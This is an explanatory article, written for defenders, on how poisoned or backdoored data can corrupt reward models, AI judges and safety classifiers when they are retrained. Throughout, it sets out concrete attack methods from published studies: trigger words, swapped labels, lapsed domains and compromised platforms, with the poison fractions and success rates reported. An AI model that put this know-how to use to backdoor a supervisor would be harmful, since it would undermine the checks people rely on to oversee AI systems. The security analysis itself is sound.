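# Poisoned and backdoored data in the retraining of AI supervisors

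## What updating an AI supervisor involves and why its data needs protection

An AI supervisor is an AI system whose scores or verdicts are used to train, rank or check another AI system. Developers rely on supervisors because a language model produces far more answers in training and use than people could grade. A reward model is a supervisor that gives each answer a number. A judge is a language model that grades or compares answers. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pointwise judges, which score one answer (5 out of 10, say), from pairwise judges, which pick the better of two. A safety classifier sorts prompts or answers into acceptable and unacceptable. The supervised model is the system whose output the supervisor scores. Researchers call it the policy in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying things and receiving rewards.

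The supervisor has the most influence in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method for making chatbots helpful and harmless. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers fine-tune a language model on example conversations. The model then writes two answers to each prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers train a reward model on those choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its answers earn high rewards. Only the reward model, acting as the supervisor, scores answers in that last stage, so the language model can learn to produce any answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

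### Why a trusted supervisor needs retraining

After an operator tests a supervisor and starts to rely on it, the supervised model keeps changing. A reward model learns from answers written by an early version of the supervised model, and training then moves the supervised model away from answers of that kind. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why even unlimited data of the old kind does not solve this problem. A reward model cannot match human preferences perfectly everywhere, so the parameters that best fit the old answers generally differ from those that best fit the new ones. In practice, the scores keep rising while the quality of the answers, as people judge it, stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

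Judges also become outdated. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On their mathematics dataset, every combination of judge and training recipe did worse on the newer answers, and retraining on newer answers helped. The judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, which matters because new questions keep arising. Both datasets have checkable right answers, so the study doesn't show how quickly a judge of tone or safety would become outdated.

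Operators also retrain supervisors to fix faults they have found. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a reward model that needed better calibration among high-scoring answers. To improve it, the developers had the best available supervised model write new answers, asked crowdworkers to compare them, and trained the next reward model on the comparisons.

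### One update, step by step

That remedy has become a standard loop, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write out as an algorithm. With a validation step added, one round goes like this:

1. The current supervised model writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. Annotators, or another AI system, mark the better answer. Each prompt with its two answers and its label is a preference pair, and the new pairs together form the update set.
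3. Developers decide how to combine the update set with data from earlier rounds, and train a new version of the supervisor.
4. They validate the new version on examples that they kept out of training.
5. They replace the old version, and the supervised model trains against the new one. Its answers then feed the next round.

Wolf and colleagues' algorithm has no fourth step and puts the new reward model straight into use. That is reasonable in a laboratory where a larger reward model supplies all the labels and nobody is attacking, but it would be a poor template for a system that takes labels from strangers.

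The third step creates a security risk. Wolf and colleagues compared three policies: train on the latest round only, keep everything, or draw a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Keeping everything worked best by a wide margin, in experiments with small models and four rounds of 1,000 prompts each. But an operator who keeps everything also keeps every bad pair, and each later version trains on those pairs again. Starting from fresh weights does not remove them, because they are still in the data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of the method, retrained its reward model 19 times during a run, each time resetting it and going once through all the labels collected so far.

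Newer methods update the supervisor more often. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the model it supervises. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates an auxiliary reward model at every training iteration, because the critiques it scores keep changing. At that pace, people cannot inspect each version before it takes effect, so most of the protection has to come from controlling the data.

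### What one preference pair does

Most reward models learn from pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives answer A the reward $r_A$ and answer B the reward $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is the sigmoid of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

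Training lowers the log loss, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice that the annotator made:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the model currently gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.69. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.17 and training narrows the gap. The slope of the loss determines how strongly the label pushes on the gap. It equals the probability that the model gave to the other choice, which is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 0.69 if the annotator chose B. So if the model's ranking is correct here, a wrong label pushes more than twice as hard as the right one would, whatever the annotator's reason for choosing B.

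Averaging protects the model from ordinary labeling mistakes. Suppose annotators would all prefer the same kind of answer in a group of similar comparisons, and 0.5% of the labels are flipped at random. The loss is then lowest when the model predicts the correct choice with probability 0.995, a reward difference of about 5.3, so the model still ranks the answers correctly. If the same number of flipped labels is instead concentrated in prompts that share one unusual word, so that every label on those prompts is wrong, a model that can detect the word can lower its loss by ranking answers normally when the word is absent and in reverse when it is present.

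Judges that write out their verdicts often learn by other methods. Singh and colleagues, for instance, had a teacher model write explanations and verdicts, sorted them by whether the verdict matched the known right answer, and then trained a judge on them. A false label harms this kind of training too, because the label determines which verdicts count as correct.

### Poisoning and the things that resemble it

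Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Honest label noise differs in purpose, which the label does not record. Tired or confused annotators make mostly scattered mistakes, while a poisoner's labels all push the model in the same direction. The distinction is less clear when honest annotators share a habit, such as favouring the longer answer, because their errors also push the model one way. Noise also makes poisoned labels harder to spot. Before any poisoning, one of Rando and Tramèr's reward models agreed with the human label on only 73% of test pairs. Whether the model or the annotators were wrong on the other 27%, a few odd labels in a thousand would hardly stand out.

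Drift is change that no attacker caused. The average score a judge gives can change because the supervised model's answers have shifted, or because a vendor has replaced the model behind the judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes telling these apart by having the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of items with fixed human labels. Since the items never change, any change in their scores beyond chance comes from the judge. The method cannot show whether an attacker caused the change.

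An attacker can also fool a supervisor without changing its training data, by giving it a crafted input such as an answer containing hidden instructions to the judge. NIST, the US standards institute, classes this kind of attack as evasion, separate from poisoning, and slides by Vassilev likewise distinguish attacks at inference time from attacks at training time. Tong and colleagues argue that crafted inputs are the lesser threat to judges, because they tend to read unnaturally, filters catch them and providers patch them quickly. This will not hold for every such attack. A more reliable difference is that an operator can block a crafted input and keep the same supervisor, whereas poisoning leaves a fault in the weights that may remain months after the attacker's last action.

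Poisoning can produce either a backdoor or a general shift in preference. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present. Rando and Tramèr studied an annotator who adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The aim is a reward model that ranks answers correctly until the word appears, then reverses its ranking. Tong and colleagues also used sentence structure and writing style as triggers. With a general shift, the supervisor comes to favour something in all its judgements, such as long answers or one company's products, without any trigger. Ordinary test data can expose a general shift if it covers the subject, but it will usually miss a backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the poisoned reward models kept their accuracy on clean test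 data.

### Validation covers one set of weights

Suppose a company retrains a judge every month on about 42,500 preference pairs, and someone who wants to change what the judge approves controls 0.5% of them. That is about 212 pairs, or seven a day. The company and its schedule are invented, but the dataset size and the number of poisoned pairs come from Rando and Tramèr. They trained a reward model rather than a judge, using a set of harmlessness comparisons of about this size, and poisoned 212 pairs in one experiment.

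The company validated its March judge carefully. In April it trains on the new pairs and gets a different set of weights, so the March results come from a model that is no longer in use. They still give some reason for confidence in the April judge, because the method and most of the people are the same. But they cannot cover whatever the April data added, which is the part an attacker would have changed.

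Replacing an AI judge with another version can change its behaviour substantially even without an attack. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how adjacent versions of three openly available models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score 93% of the time, and replacing 3.1 with it changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, so a reader who sampled them might not have noticed a problem. The change from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 was much milder, with scores becoming more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation.

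Studies of other replacements also show that a successor needs its own validation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) followed essay-scoring judges through five version changes, and no new version passed a statistical test of equivalence with its predecessor. Within the Sonnet family, one update moved scores by 45 points and the next moved them by 133 points in the opposite direction. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer versions of a model, given an unchanged prompt, were not consistently better at judging search results. These replacements were all vendors' new releases, which probably differ from their predecessors more than a model retrained on one month of preference data would, so they are little guide to the size of the change to expect from a monthly update.

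### Freezing the supervisor

The company could stop updating the March judge. New pairs could not affect its weights, so the 212 would do no harm. Crafted inputs would still work, and so would any backdoor in place by March. The judge would also become outdated, and the evidence on how quickly is mixed.

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best case for freezing a supervisor. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a mathematical solution would turn out correct, froze it, and used it as the only source of reward for another model. In the stable runs, the frozen model's ability to rank solutions showed no significant decline over 310 training steps. The supervised model finished with an average of 41.1% on four test suites, compared with 41.8% for one trained with true labels. The method failed when the answers stopped resembling those the frozen model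 had learned from. When answers were cut off at 1,024 tokens, almost none reached a conclusion. The supervised model's success rate in training rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, while its validation accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. The results cover only mathematics and one family of small models.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar result in simulated environments, where freezing the reward model was enough if it had already captured the true goal but otherwise led to exploitation and collapse. Updating it without any check would not have helped, because it would have learned the corrupted reward. Retraining on good labels does better, but in Wolf and colleagues' experiments some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, and most methods gained little after the third.

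A middle course is to retrain the supervisor without new data. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old preference pairs so that those resembling the supervised model's current answers count for more. On a summarisation task, this raised the supervised model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. Reweighting explains only part of the gain, because the method also relaxes the penalty that keeps the supervised model close to an earlier version of itself. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone accounted for about 8 of the 12 points gained. Retraining this way would give outsiders no new chance to write to the company's data. But any poison in the old pairs would remain, and the company would still have to validate the April judge's new weights.

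## Finding out who can write to the update data

An operator can list the people and systems that affect an update set by working backwards from the file that the training program will read. For each prompt, answer and label in the file, the operator asks who wrote it, who could have changed it since, and which systems it passed through. Prompts may come from users, annotators or a public dataset, and some quote web pages. Labels may come from annotators, another AI system, or users who click on the answer they like. Staff and software then merge this data into one file.

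A list compiled from contracts and invoices would include the labelling firm but leave out the owner of a quoted web page and the volunteer who maintains a software library that the firm uses.

### Three questions about each party

For each party on the list, the operator needs to know what it can change. Tong and colleagues divide attackers on a judge's training data by three choices:

- Can the party choose the inputs, meaning the text that the judge reads?
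- Can it choose the labels, meaning the scores or preferences that the judge learns to reproduce?
- Can it choose which examples to alter? An annotator works on whatever tasks arrive, while someone who can edit the whole file can look for the examples where a change would do the most harm.

They combine the answers into three levels of access. At the minimal level, web poisoning, the attacker publishes text and hopes a developer will collect it. The attacker chooses the inputs but doesn't control their labels or which examples end up in training. The attacker can still guess the labels. For example, an honest annotator will probably give a high score to a very good answer that contains a trigger, and the judge may then learn to connect the trigger with high scores.

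At the partial level, a malicious annotator chooses inputs and labels but not which examples the developer trains on. Tong and colleagues base this case on a public dataset of harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons, for which annotators wrote instructions and then rated two answers to each.

Full access, which they call weight poisoning, means control of all three. Their main example is an attacker who trains a bad model and publishes its weights for others to download. They also place internal sabotage and hacking at this access level, and describe such cases as severe but impractical. In a monthly update, weight poisoning covers two different problems. Someone who can edit the merged file can change any pair in it. A supplier of the starting weights can plant a backdoor without changing any pairs, so an operator who checks only the update set would miss it.

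Tong and colleagues found that attacks did more damage at the higher levels, which is a reason to establish each party's access first. But the three levels cover only three of the eight possible combinations of answers to three yes-or-no questions, and some real parties fit none of them. For example, a user who votes on a chatbot's responses chooses the prompt and the label, but the model writes the responses. Training software may be able to swap the labels in a file without changing its text. It is safer to record the answers to the three questions separately, split "inputs" into prompts and responses, and add the number of pairs that the party could affect.

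### Web authors and dataset publishers

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because the images would be too costly or legally risky to distribute. Each user downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that the images a later user receives can therefore differ from those the maintainer collected. When a web domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

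The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and returned an error message in place of each image. While tracking these requests, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned the same domains could have poisoned.

The new owner of a lapsed domain cannot change the captions, but the captions are public, so a buyer can look for domains whose images already have a suitable one. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A similar attack made an image safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. A safety filter is itself a supervisor, so this result shows that controlling only the inputs can be enough to change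 what a supervisor approves.

Their other attack targeted Wikipedia. Volunteers there undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia makes twice a month, and a snapshot keeps a bad edit even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given page. From past edit records, the researchers estimated that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. They acknowledge that limits on editing and bans on abusive accounts would lower that figure. Of 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, which matters for supervisors that grade answers in those languages.

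The researchers found no sign that anyone had used this opportunity to poison the data. They searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content, and none looked malicious. After they reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader reject an image that has changed. Three large datasets that came out after the paper's first release had no hashes.

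Preference datasets are far smaller, and publishers generally distribute them as files, so attackers buying lapsed domains are less of a concern. A web author can still reach the update set when a prompt quotes a page or when the supervised model uses search results in its answers. The publisher of a preference dataset has much more power, because it can change prompts, answers and labels together in any row. Carlini and colleagues assumed that maintainers were honest, so their estimates leave this case out. An operator who downloads a fresh copy of a public dataset for every update has to trust its publisher each time.

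### Users who give feedback

Chatbot providers collect votes from users and train on them, as OpenAI did for its GPT-4o update of April 2025. Many people have considered this low-risk, because users can only react to what the model writes and thousands of other votes dilute any one person's. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests that view with an attacker who has an ordinary account. The attacker writes prompts designed to make the model sometimes give a false answer, then votes for that answer when it appears.

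The researchers simulated the votes instead of collecting them from a live service. They mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 from an ordinary feedback dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on the mixture. In one test, the model had to choose between a false description of a nonexistent animal and a correct statement that the animal isn't real. It chose the false description 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how closely the attacker's prompts resembled the test question. When the attacker could write directly to the training data, the figure was 97%. Limiting the attacker to prompts and votes therefore weakened the attack but did not stop it.

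The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers asked open questions. With the same amount of poisoned data, and in several larger tests, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and about some false financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half poisoned, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code. After training on votes for code that skips a security check, the model left out the check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can strengthen a habit the model already has more easily than it can teach a new fact.

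They also repeated the animal test with direct preference optimisation, a widely used training method that learns from pairs. They call the results comparable, but the reported rates are much lower: 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% for open questions. Anyone who quotes the 65% should also mention the training method.

The experiments trained a chat model directly on the votes, with no reward model or judge in between, so they give only indirect evidence about supervisors. The multiple-choice results may be more relevant than the open-question results, because picking the better of two given statements is close to what a pairwise judge does, and a judge seldom has to answer an open question about an invented animal. If so, user feedback could be more dangerous to a judge than to the chatbot, but finding out would require running the experiment on a judge.

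Dilution also gave less protection than one would expect. In a multiple-choice test on false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time with no poison in the training data, and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. A single determined user can cast 100 votes, so an operator should record the maximum number of votes one account can contribute, as well as the total from all users.

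### Annotators, labelling firms and AI labellers

An annotator controls the labels on each task they are assigned, and often writes the prompts too. The labelling firm that employs the annotators can change anything in the data it delivers. It also writes or passes on the instructions on which answers annotators should prefer. Someone who changed those instructions could shift thousands of labels without editing any of them directly, because honest annotators would follow the new instructions.

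Poor document security at a labelling firm can let outsiders change its files. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a large labelling firm, had kept 85 documents, thousands of pages in all, as public Google Docs for projects with Google, Meta and xAI. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the documents included internal instructions and training data. Anyone with a link could open the documents and edit some of them, though the reporting does not show that any outsider made changes.

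An earlier Scale AI project had a different problem, which was bad data. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that experts in the relevant fields were supposed to staff a programme for training Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors filled it with gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT models. Nobody has shown that these contributors meant to change a model's behaviour, so this is not a known case of poisoning. But an operator who had written "subject experts" on the list of parties would have been wrong about who was contributing and would have omitted the GPT models that generated some of the text.

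Other operators use an AI labeller on purpose, as Wolf and colleagues did. The labeller chooses only the labels, but its vendor can replace it, an attacker may have poisoned it during its own training, and anyone whose text it reads can try to influence its labels with hidden instructions. A web author normally has no influence over labels, but can gain some if an AI labeller reads the author's page as part of a prompt. The supervised model can gain influence in the same way through its answers.

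### Software and staff that handle the files

Between collection and training, the data passes through programs that the operator did not write. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes how a dishonest training platform could take a customer's preference pairs, look for pairs on a topic its owner cares about, and swap the chosen and rejected answers before training the reward model. The customer's own copy of the data would stay clean, so inspecting it would not reveal the swap.

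They simulated this with 6,192 harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons, for a customer who wanted a reward model that discouraged hate speech. A classifier marked 25% of the comparisons as containing hate speech. When the platform reversed all of those pairs, the accuracy of a reward model built on DistilBERT, a small language model, fell from 65.74% to 59.08%. The accuracy of one built on the smallest version of GPT-2 fell from 66.65% to 63.36%. When the platform reversed only half of those pairs, the GPT-2 model still scored 66.00%, a drop small enough to overlook. In general, the poisoned reward models gave higher rewards than the clean ones on separate examples related to hate speech. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers did not claim that any existing platform behaves this way. They noted that users had downloaded one open-source library for this kind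 of training more than 8 million times, so a compromised release could reach many operators.

Attackers have already tampered with software used by Mercor, which hires specialists to produce training data for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. TechInformed reports that two unauthorised versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services, appeared in late March 2026 after someone compromised a maintainer's account. In a statement on the incident, Mercor (2026) said that the attacker had designed these versions to steal login credentials from any system that installed them, and confirmed that the attack had affected its own systems.

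What the intruders obtained is less certain. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the breach may have exposed company and user data. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* cites reports that the intruders may have reached datasets used by Mercor's clients, and that Meta paused its work with the firm. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor had not confirmed the amount or the material's authenticity. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, also says it is unclear how much annotated data the attackers exposed.

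The confirmed harm at Mercor is a breach that may have exposed data, and it does not include altered training examples. The incident is still relevant to poisoning because stolen credentials can give an intruder the employee's access, including any right to edit deliveries. After a breach at a supplier, the operator should ask which of the affected accounts could write to the data, as well as what the attackers copied.

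The operator's own staff belong on the list for the same reason. Tong and colleagues mention internal sabotage without giving an example, but an engineer who merges the monthly file has full access to the update set.

### The list for a 42,500-pair update

Suppose the hypothetical company that retrains its judge on 42,500 pairs a month lists where they come from. A labelling firm delivers 30,000 pairs from 60 annotators, who label 500 each. Users supply 6,500 through their votes, and the company accepts no more than 10 from any account. Another 4,000 come from a public dataset, and 1,000 of those have prompts that quote web pages. An AI labeller marks the remaining 2,000. The supervised model wrote the answers in every pair except those from the public dataset.

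One annotator could supply more than twice the 212 pairs that Rando and Tramèr poisoned. A user would need 22 accounts to supply 212, or one account if the company removed its limit. These comparisons are fair because annotators and users control both the prompt and the label, as the attacker did in that experiment. Web authors don't control the labels, so 212 pairs from them would probably have less effect. The limits work only if each account belongs to a different person, which the company would have to check.

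Several parties can affect the same pair, so the rows in the table overlap and the last column adds up to more than 42,500.

| Party | Can it choose the text? | Can it choose the labels? | Can it choose which pairs to alter? | Most pairs it could affect in one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | Prompts | Yes | No, only among assigned tasks | 500 |
| Labelling firm, or an intruder with its credentials | Prompts and answers | Yes | Within its delivery | 30,000 |
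| One user account | Prompts | Yes | No, only among its own votes | 10 |
| Authors of quoted web pages | Part of the prompt | No | No | 1,000 for all pages together |
| Publisher of the public dataset | Prompts and answers | Yes | Within its dataset | 4,000 |
| AI labeller, or its vendor | No | Yes | Within the pairs it labels | 2,000 |
| Supervised model | Answers | No | No | 38,500 |
| Staff and software that handle the merged file | Prompts and answers | Yes | Yes | 42,500 |
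| Supplier of the starting weights | No | No | No | None, but it controls the model that training starts from |

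## Estimating how much bad data would corrupt a supervisor

An operator who knows that one annotator could affect 500 pairs also needs to know what 500 bad pairs could do to the supervisor. Researchers have studied this by poisoning a known part of a training set and testing the resulting supervisor. In some experiments, poisoning less than 1% of the data reversed the supervisor's judgements, while in others poisoning 10% had almost no effect. Much of the difference comes from how much the attacker controlled and how many honest examples contradicted the poison.

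### Backdoors in reward models

To test their backdoor, Rando and Tramèr added the secret word to every prompt in a test set of about 2,200 pairs and counted how often the reward model gave the harmless answer the higher score. Without poisoning, a model with 7 billion parameters did so 73.3% of the time and one with 13 billion 76.3% of the time. When 212 of the training pairs, or 0.5%, were poisoned, these rates fell to 42.5% and 45.1%. On prompts without the word, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

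Random guessing would score 50%, so both poisoned models preferred the harmful answer more than half the time. A model that reversed all its usual rankings would score about 27%. The smaller model scored 28.2% with 5% of the data poisoned and 27.2% with 10%. The first 212 pairs therefore produced about two thirds of the largest possible effect, and ten times as many produced nearly all of it.

Choosing the pairs carefully made less difference than one might expect. The researchers simulated an attacker who picked the pairs with the widest gap in harmfulness between the two answers. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, this attacker did slightly worse than one who poisoned pairs at random, leaving accuracy at 49.1%. At 3% the careful attacker did better, leaving accuracy at 29.0%, compared with 38.2% for random poisoning. Poisoning only prompts about one topic, such as murder, left accuracy at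 54.4% with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 36.3% with 1%. The researchers also tried six other triggers, including one of a single character, and all worked.

### Judges and safety classifiers

Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of a judge's training data, a share 20 times larger. The judge, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, scored answers from 1 to 5. They tested it on answers from a second model, which they had trained to put the trigger in every answer. The second model's answers to 80 test prompts were poor, and GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model used for comparison, gave them an average score of about 1.7. The table shows the average scores that the poisoned judge and a clean judge gave these answers.

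| Attacker's access | Rare word as trigger | Writing style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning: text only | 1.31 to 2.33 | 1.55 to 1.24 | 1.39 to 1.34 |
| Malicious annotator: text and labels | 1.35 to 2.96 | 2.38 to 4.62 | 1.38 to 1.70 |
| Full access: text, labels and choice of examples | 1.51 to 4.90 | 1.77 to 4.00 | 1.77 to 4.71 |

Web poisoning had little effect. Of the three triggers, only the rare word raised the score, by about one point on a five-point scale, and even then only 1.25% of the answers got the top mark. Scores fell slightly with the other two triggers. The paper's summary reports a 20% score inflation for this level of access, which probably refers to the one-point rise.

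The malicious annotator's results depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a writing style, 85% of answers received the top mark, but when it was a sentence structure, only 10% did. An attacker with full access got the top mark for more than 60% of answers with every trigger. This attacker changed only examples that had not already received the top mark, so only the trigger could explain their new scores.

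This study's most quoted result is that poisoning 1% of the data raised the average score from 1.4 to 4.6. The judge gave the top mark to 81.2% of answers in that test. But the attacker had full access, so the result applies to someone who can edit the merged file and does not show what an annotator could do with 1% of the data.

The results were different for pairwise judges. With full access, the attacker raised its model's win rate from 22.5% to 95.0%. The malicious annotator's win rate fell from 27.5% to 25.0%, while web poisoning raised the rate from 18.8% to 31.2%. All three attacks also reduced the judge's clean accuracy, which the researchers measured as agreement with GPT-4o-mini, from 78.8% to between 43.8% and 65.0%. An operator who compared the poisoned judge with its predecessor on ordinary examples would probably have noticed the drop. The results for pointwise judges are harder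 to interpret because their clean accuracy was only 42.5% before poisoning and ranged from 23.8% to 55.0% afterward.

An attacker can put the trigger in the user's instruction or the scoring rubric instead of the answer. With full access and 10% poisoning, a trigger in the instruction raised the average score from 1.46 to 3.81, and one in the rubric raised it from 1.48 to 4.44. The instruction result matters to any operator whose users write the prompts.

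Tong and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the training data for a small safety classifier, Llama-3.1-1B-Guard. It then passed unsafe text as safe in 82.9% of test cases, up from 45.0% without poison, while its clean accuracy stayed at 92.7%. The unpoisoned version already failed on nearly half of these cases, so the poison accounts for about 38 percentage points of the 82.9%. The same share of poison had a much larger effect on a document-ranking model, which put the attacker's document first for 96.9% of queries, compared with 0.7% without poison.

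### Shifts without a trigger

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested general shifts in preference with six names, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. For each name, the researchers ran one attack to promote favourable mentions and another to promote unfavourable ones. They used a language model to rewrite good answers so that they mentioned the name in the desired way, then added pairs containing the rewritten answers to two public preference datasets. The reward model had 3 billion parameters.

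The test compared the attacker's answer with the answer people had originally preferred. On a dataset of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, a clean reward model chose the attacker's answer 22.2% of the time. After the researchers added 2,000 poisoned pairs, equal to 4.6% of the dataset, it did so 87.8% of the time. Training had not included this comparison, because the poisoned pairs set the attacker's answers only against answers people had rejected or against the opposite opinion. The model's accuracy on ordinary pairs was 71.8% both before and after the poisoning.

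The second dataset held 349,000 comparisons taken from votes on Reddit. Poisoning 3,500 pairs, or 1%, raised the rate from 64.7% to 89.8%. The final rate was about as high as on the first dataset, but the poison added 25 percentage points, compared with 66 on the first. The clean model already preferred most of the rewritten answers, perhaps because they read better than the Reddit posts.

A preference for a general quality such as length was harder to create. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels on 5% of a set of harmlessness comparisons, choosing pairs in which the annotator had preferred the shorter answer. They looked for pairs that differed greatly in length but little in quality, to limit the damage to the reward model's other judgements. The clean reward model preferred the longer answer in 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%. Swapping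 random pairs in which the shorter answer had been preferred produced 46.1%. The poisoned model's accuracy on safety fell only slightly, from 69.9% to 69.0%.

At the other extreme, an attacker may care about a single answer. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) took the answer that a clean reward model liked least and tried to make it win. They could see the whole dataset and choose which labels to change, but could change nothing else. On a set of 30,000 safety comparisons, changing 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, was enough for complete success. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost. They note that the dataset repeats many of its answers, so an attacker can find most of the comparisons that involve the target and reverse them.

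The same approach was less effective on other datasets. On Amazon product reviews, it succeeded 60% to 70% of the time with 1% of the labels changed and always with 5%. In two of three simulated robot tasks, it succeeded slightly more than half the time even with 10%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the dataset matters a great deal, so a percentage from one study is a poor guide to how much bad data would corrupt another supervisor.

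### How honest pairs limit the damage

A simplified reward model shows why some shifts need so much more poison than others. The model is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a supervisor. Suppose the reward is a sum of weights, one for each feature of the answer, and that mentioning a certain brand has the weight $w$. In $n$ poisoned pairs, the label favours an answer that mentions the brand over one that doesn't. In $m$ honest pairs, the label favours the answer without the brand. If the answers are otherwise equal, the Bradley-Terry loss on all these pairs is:

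$$L(w) = -n \ln \sigma(w) - m \ln \sigma(-w)$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero. That happens when the predicted probability of preferring the brand equals the share of labels that favour it:

$$\sigma(w) = \frac{n}{n+m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \ln\frac{n}{m}$$

Pairs in which both answers mention the brand, or neither does, do not affect $w$, because the feature cancels out of the difference between the two rewards. The formula also does not include the size of the whole dataset.

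Suppose an attacker supplies 212 pairs that favor the answer with the brand, and 4,000 honest pairs favor the answer without it. Then $w = \ln(212/4{,}000) = -2.94$, and the model prefers the answer without the brand 95% of the time. If the honest pairs are instead split evenly, with 2,000 on each side, the attacker's pairs raise $w$ from 0 to $\ln(2{,}212/2{,}000) = 0.10$, and the model prefers the answer with the brand 52.5% of the time.

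If no honest pairs oppose the poisoned ones, $m = 0$ and the formula gives no finite weight. Every increase in $w$ lowers the loss, so the weight grows until training ends or regularisation, a penalty on large weights, stops it. If the penalty adds $w^2/2$ to the total loss, 212 poisoned pairs bring the weight to 3.96, and the model prefers the brand 98% of the time. With only 20 poisoned pairs, the weight still reaches 2.13, and the model prefers the brand 89% of the time.

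When the trigger is a word in the prompt, the relevant feature is a combination, such as a harmful answer to a prompt that contains the word. The word alone would cancel out, since both answers respond to the same prompt. If nobody else uses the word, no clean pair contradicts the poison, and $m$ is 0. The weight on the combination must still outgrow the general penalty for harmful answers that the model has learned from the clean pairs. Real reward models also do not keep a separate weight for each feature, so clean pairs somewhat affect how they score answers to triggered prompts. This may be why 212 pairs did not fully reverse Rando and Tramèr's models.

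Experiments with different triggers mostly fit this explanation. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned 3% of the preference pairs to train chat models to name a company, a politician or a political topic whenever a phrase appeared in the prompt. When the phrase was an everyday question, Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla 5.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did, compared with 93.6 points for a phrase that made no sense in the conversation. Honest users often write the everyday question, so the model's training data probably included it many times without Tesla in the answer. One exception was an emoticon, which worked no better than the everyday question on the same model.

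Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Almost every pair of answers differs in length, so many honest labels affect what a model learns about length. When the researchers used 5% of the labels to promote exclamation marks instead of length, the trained chat model's rate of using these marks rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

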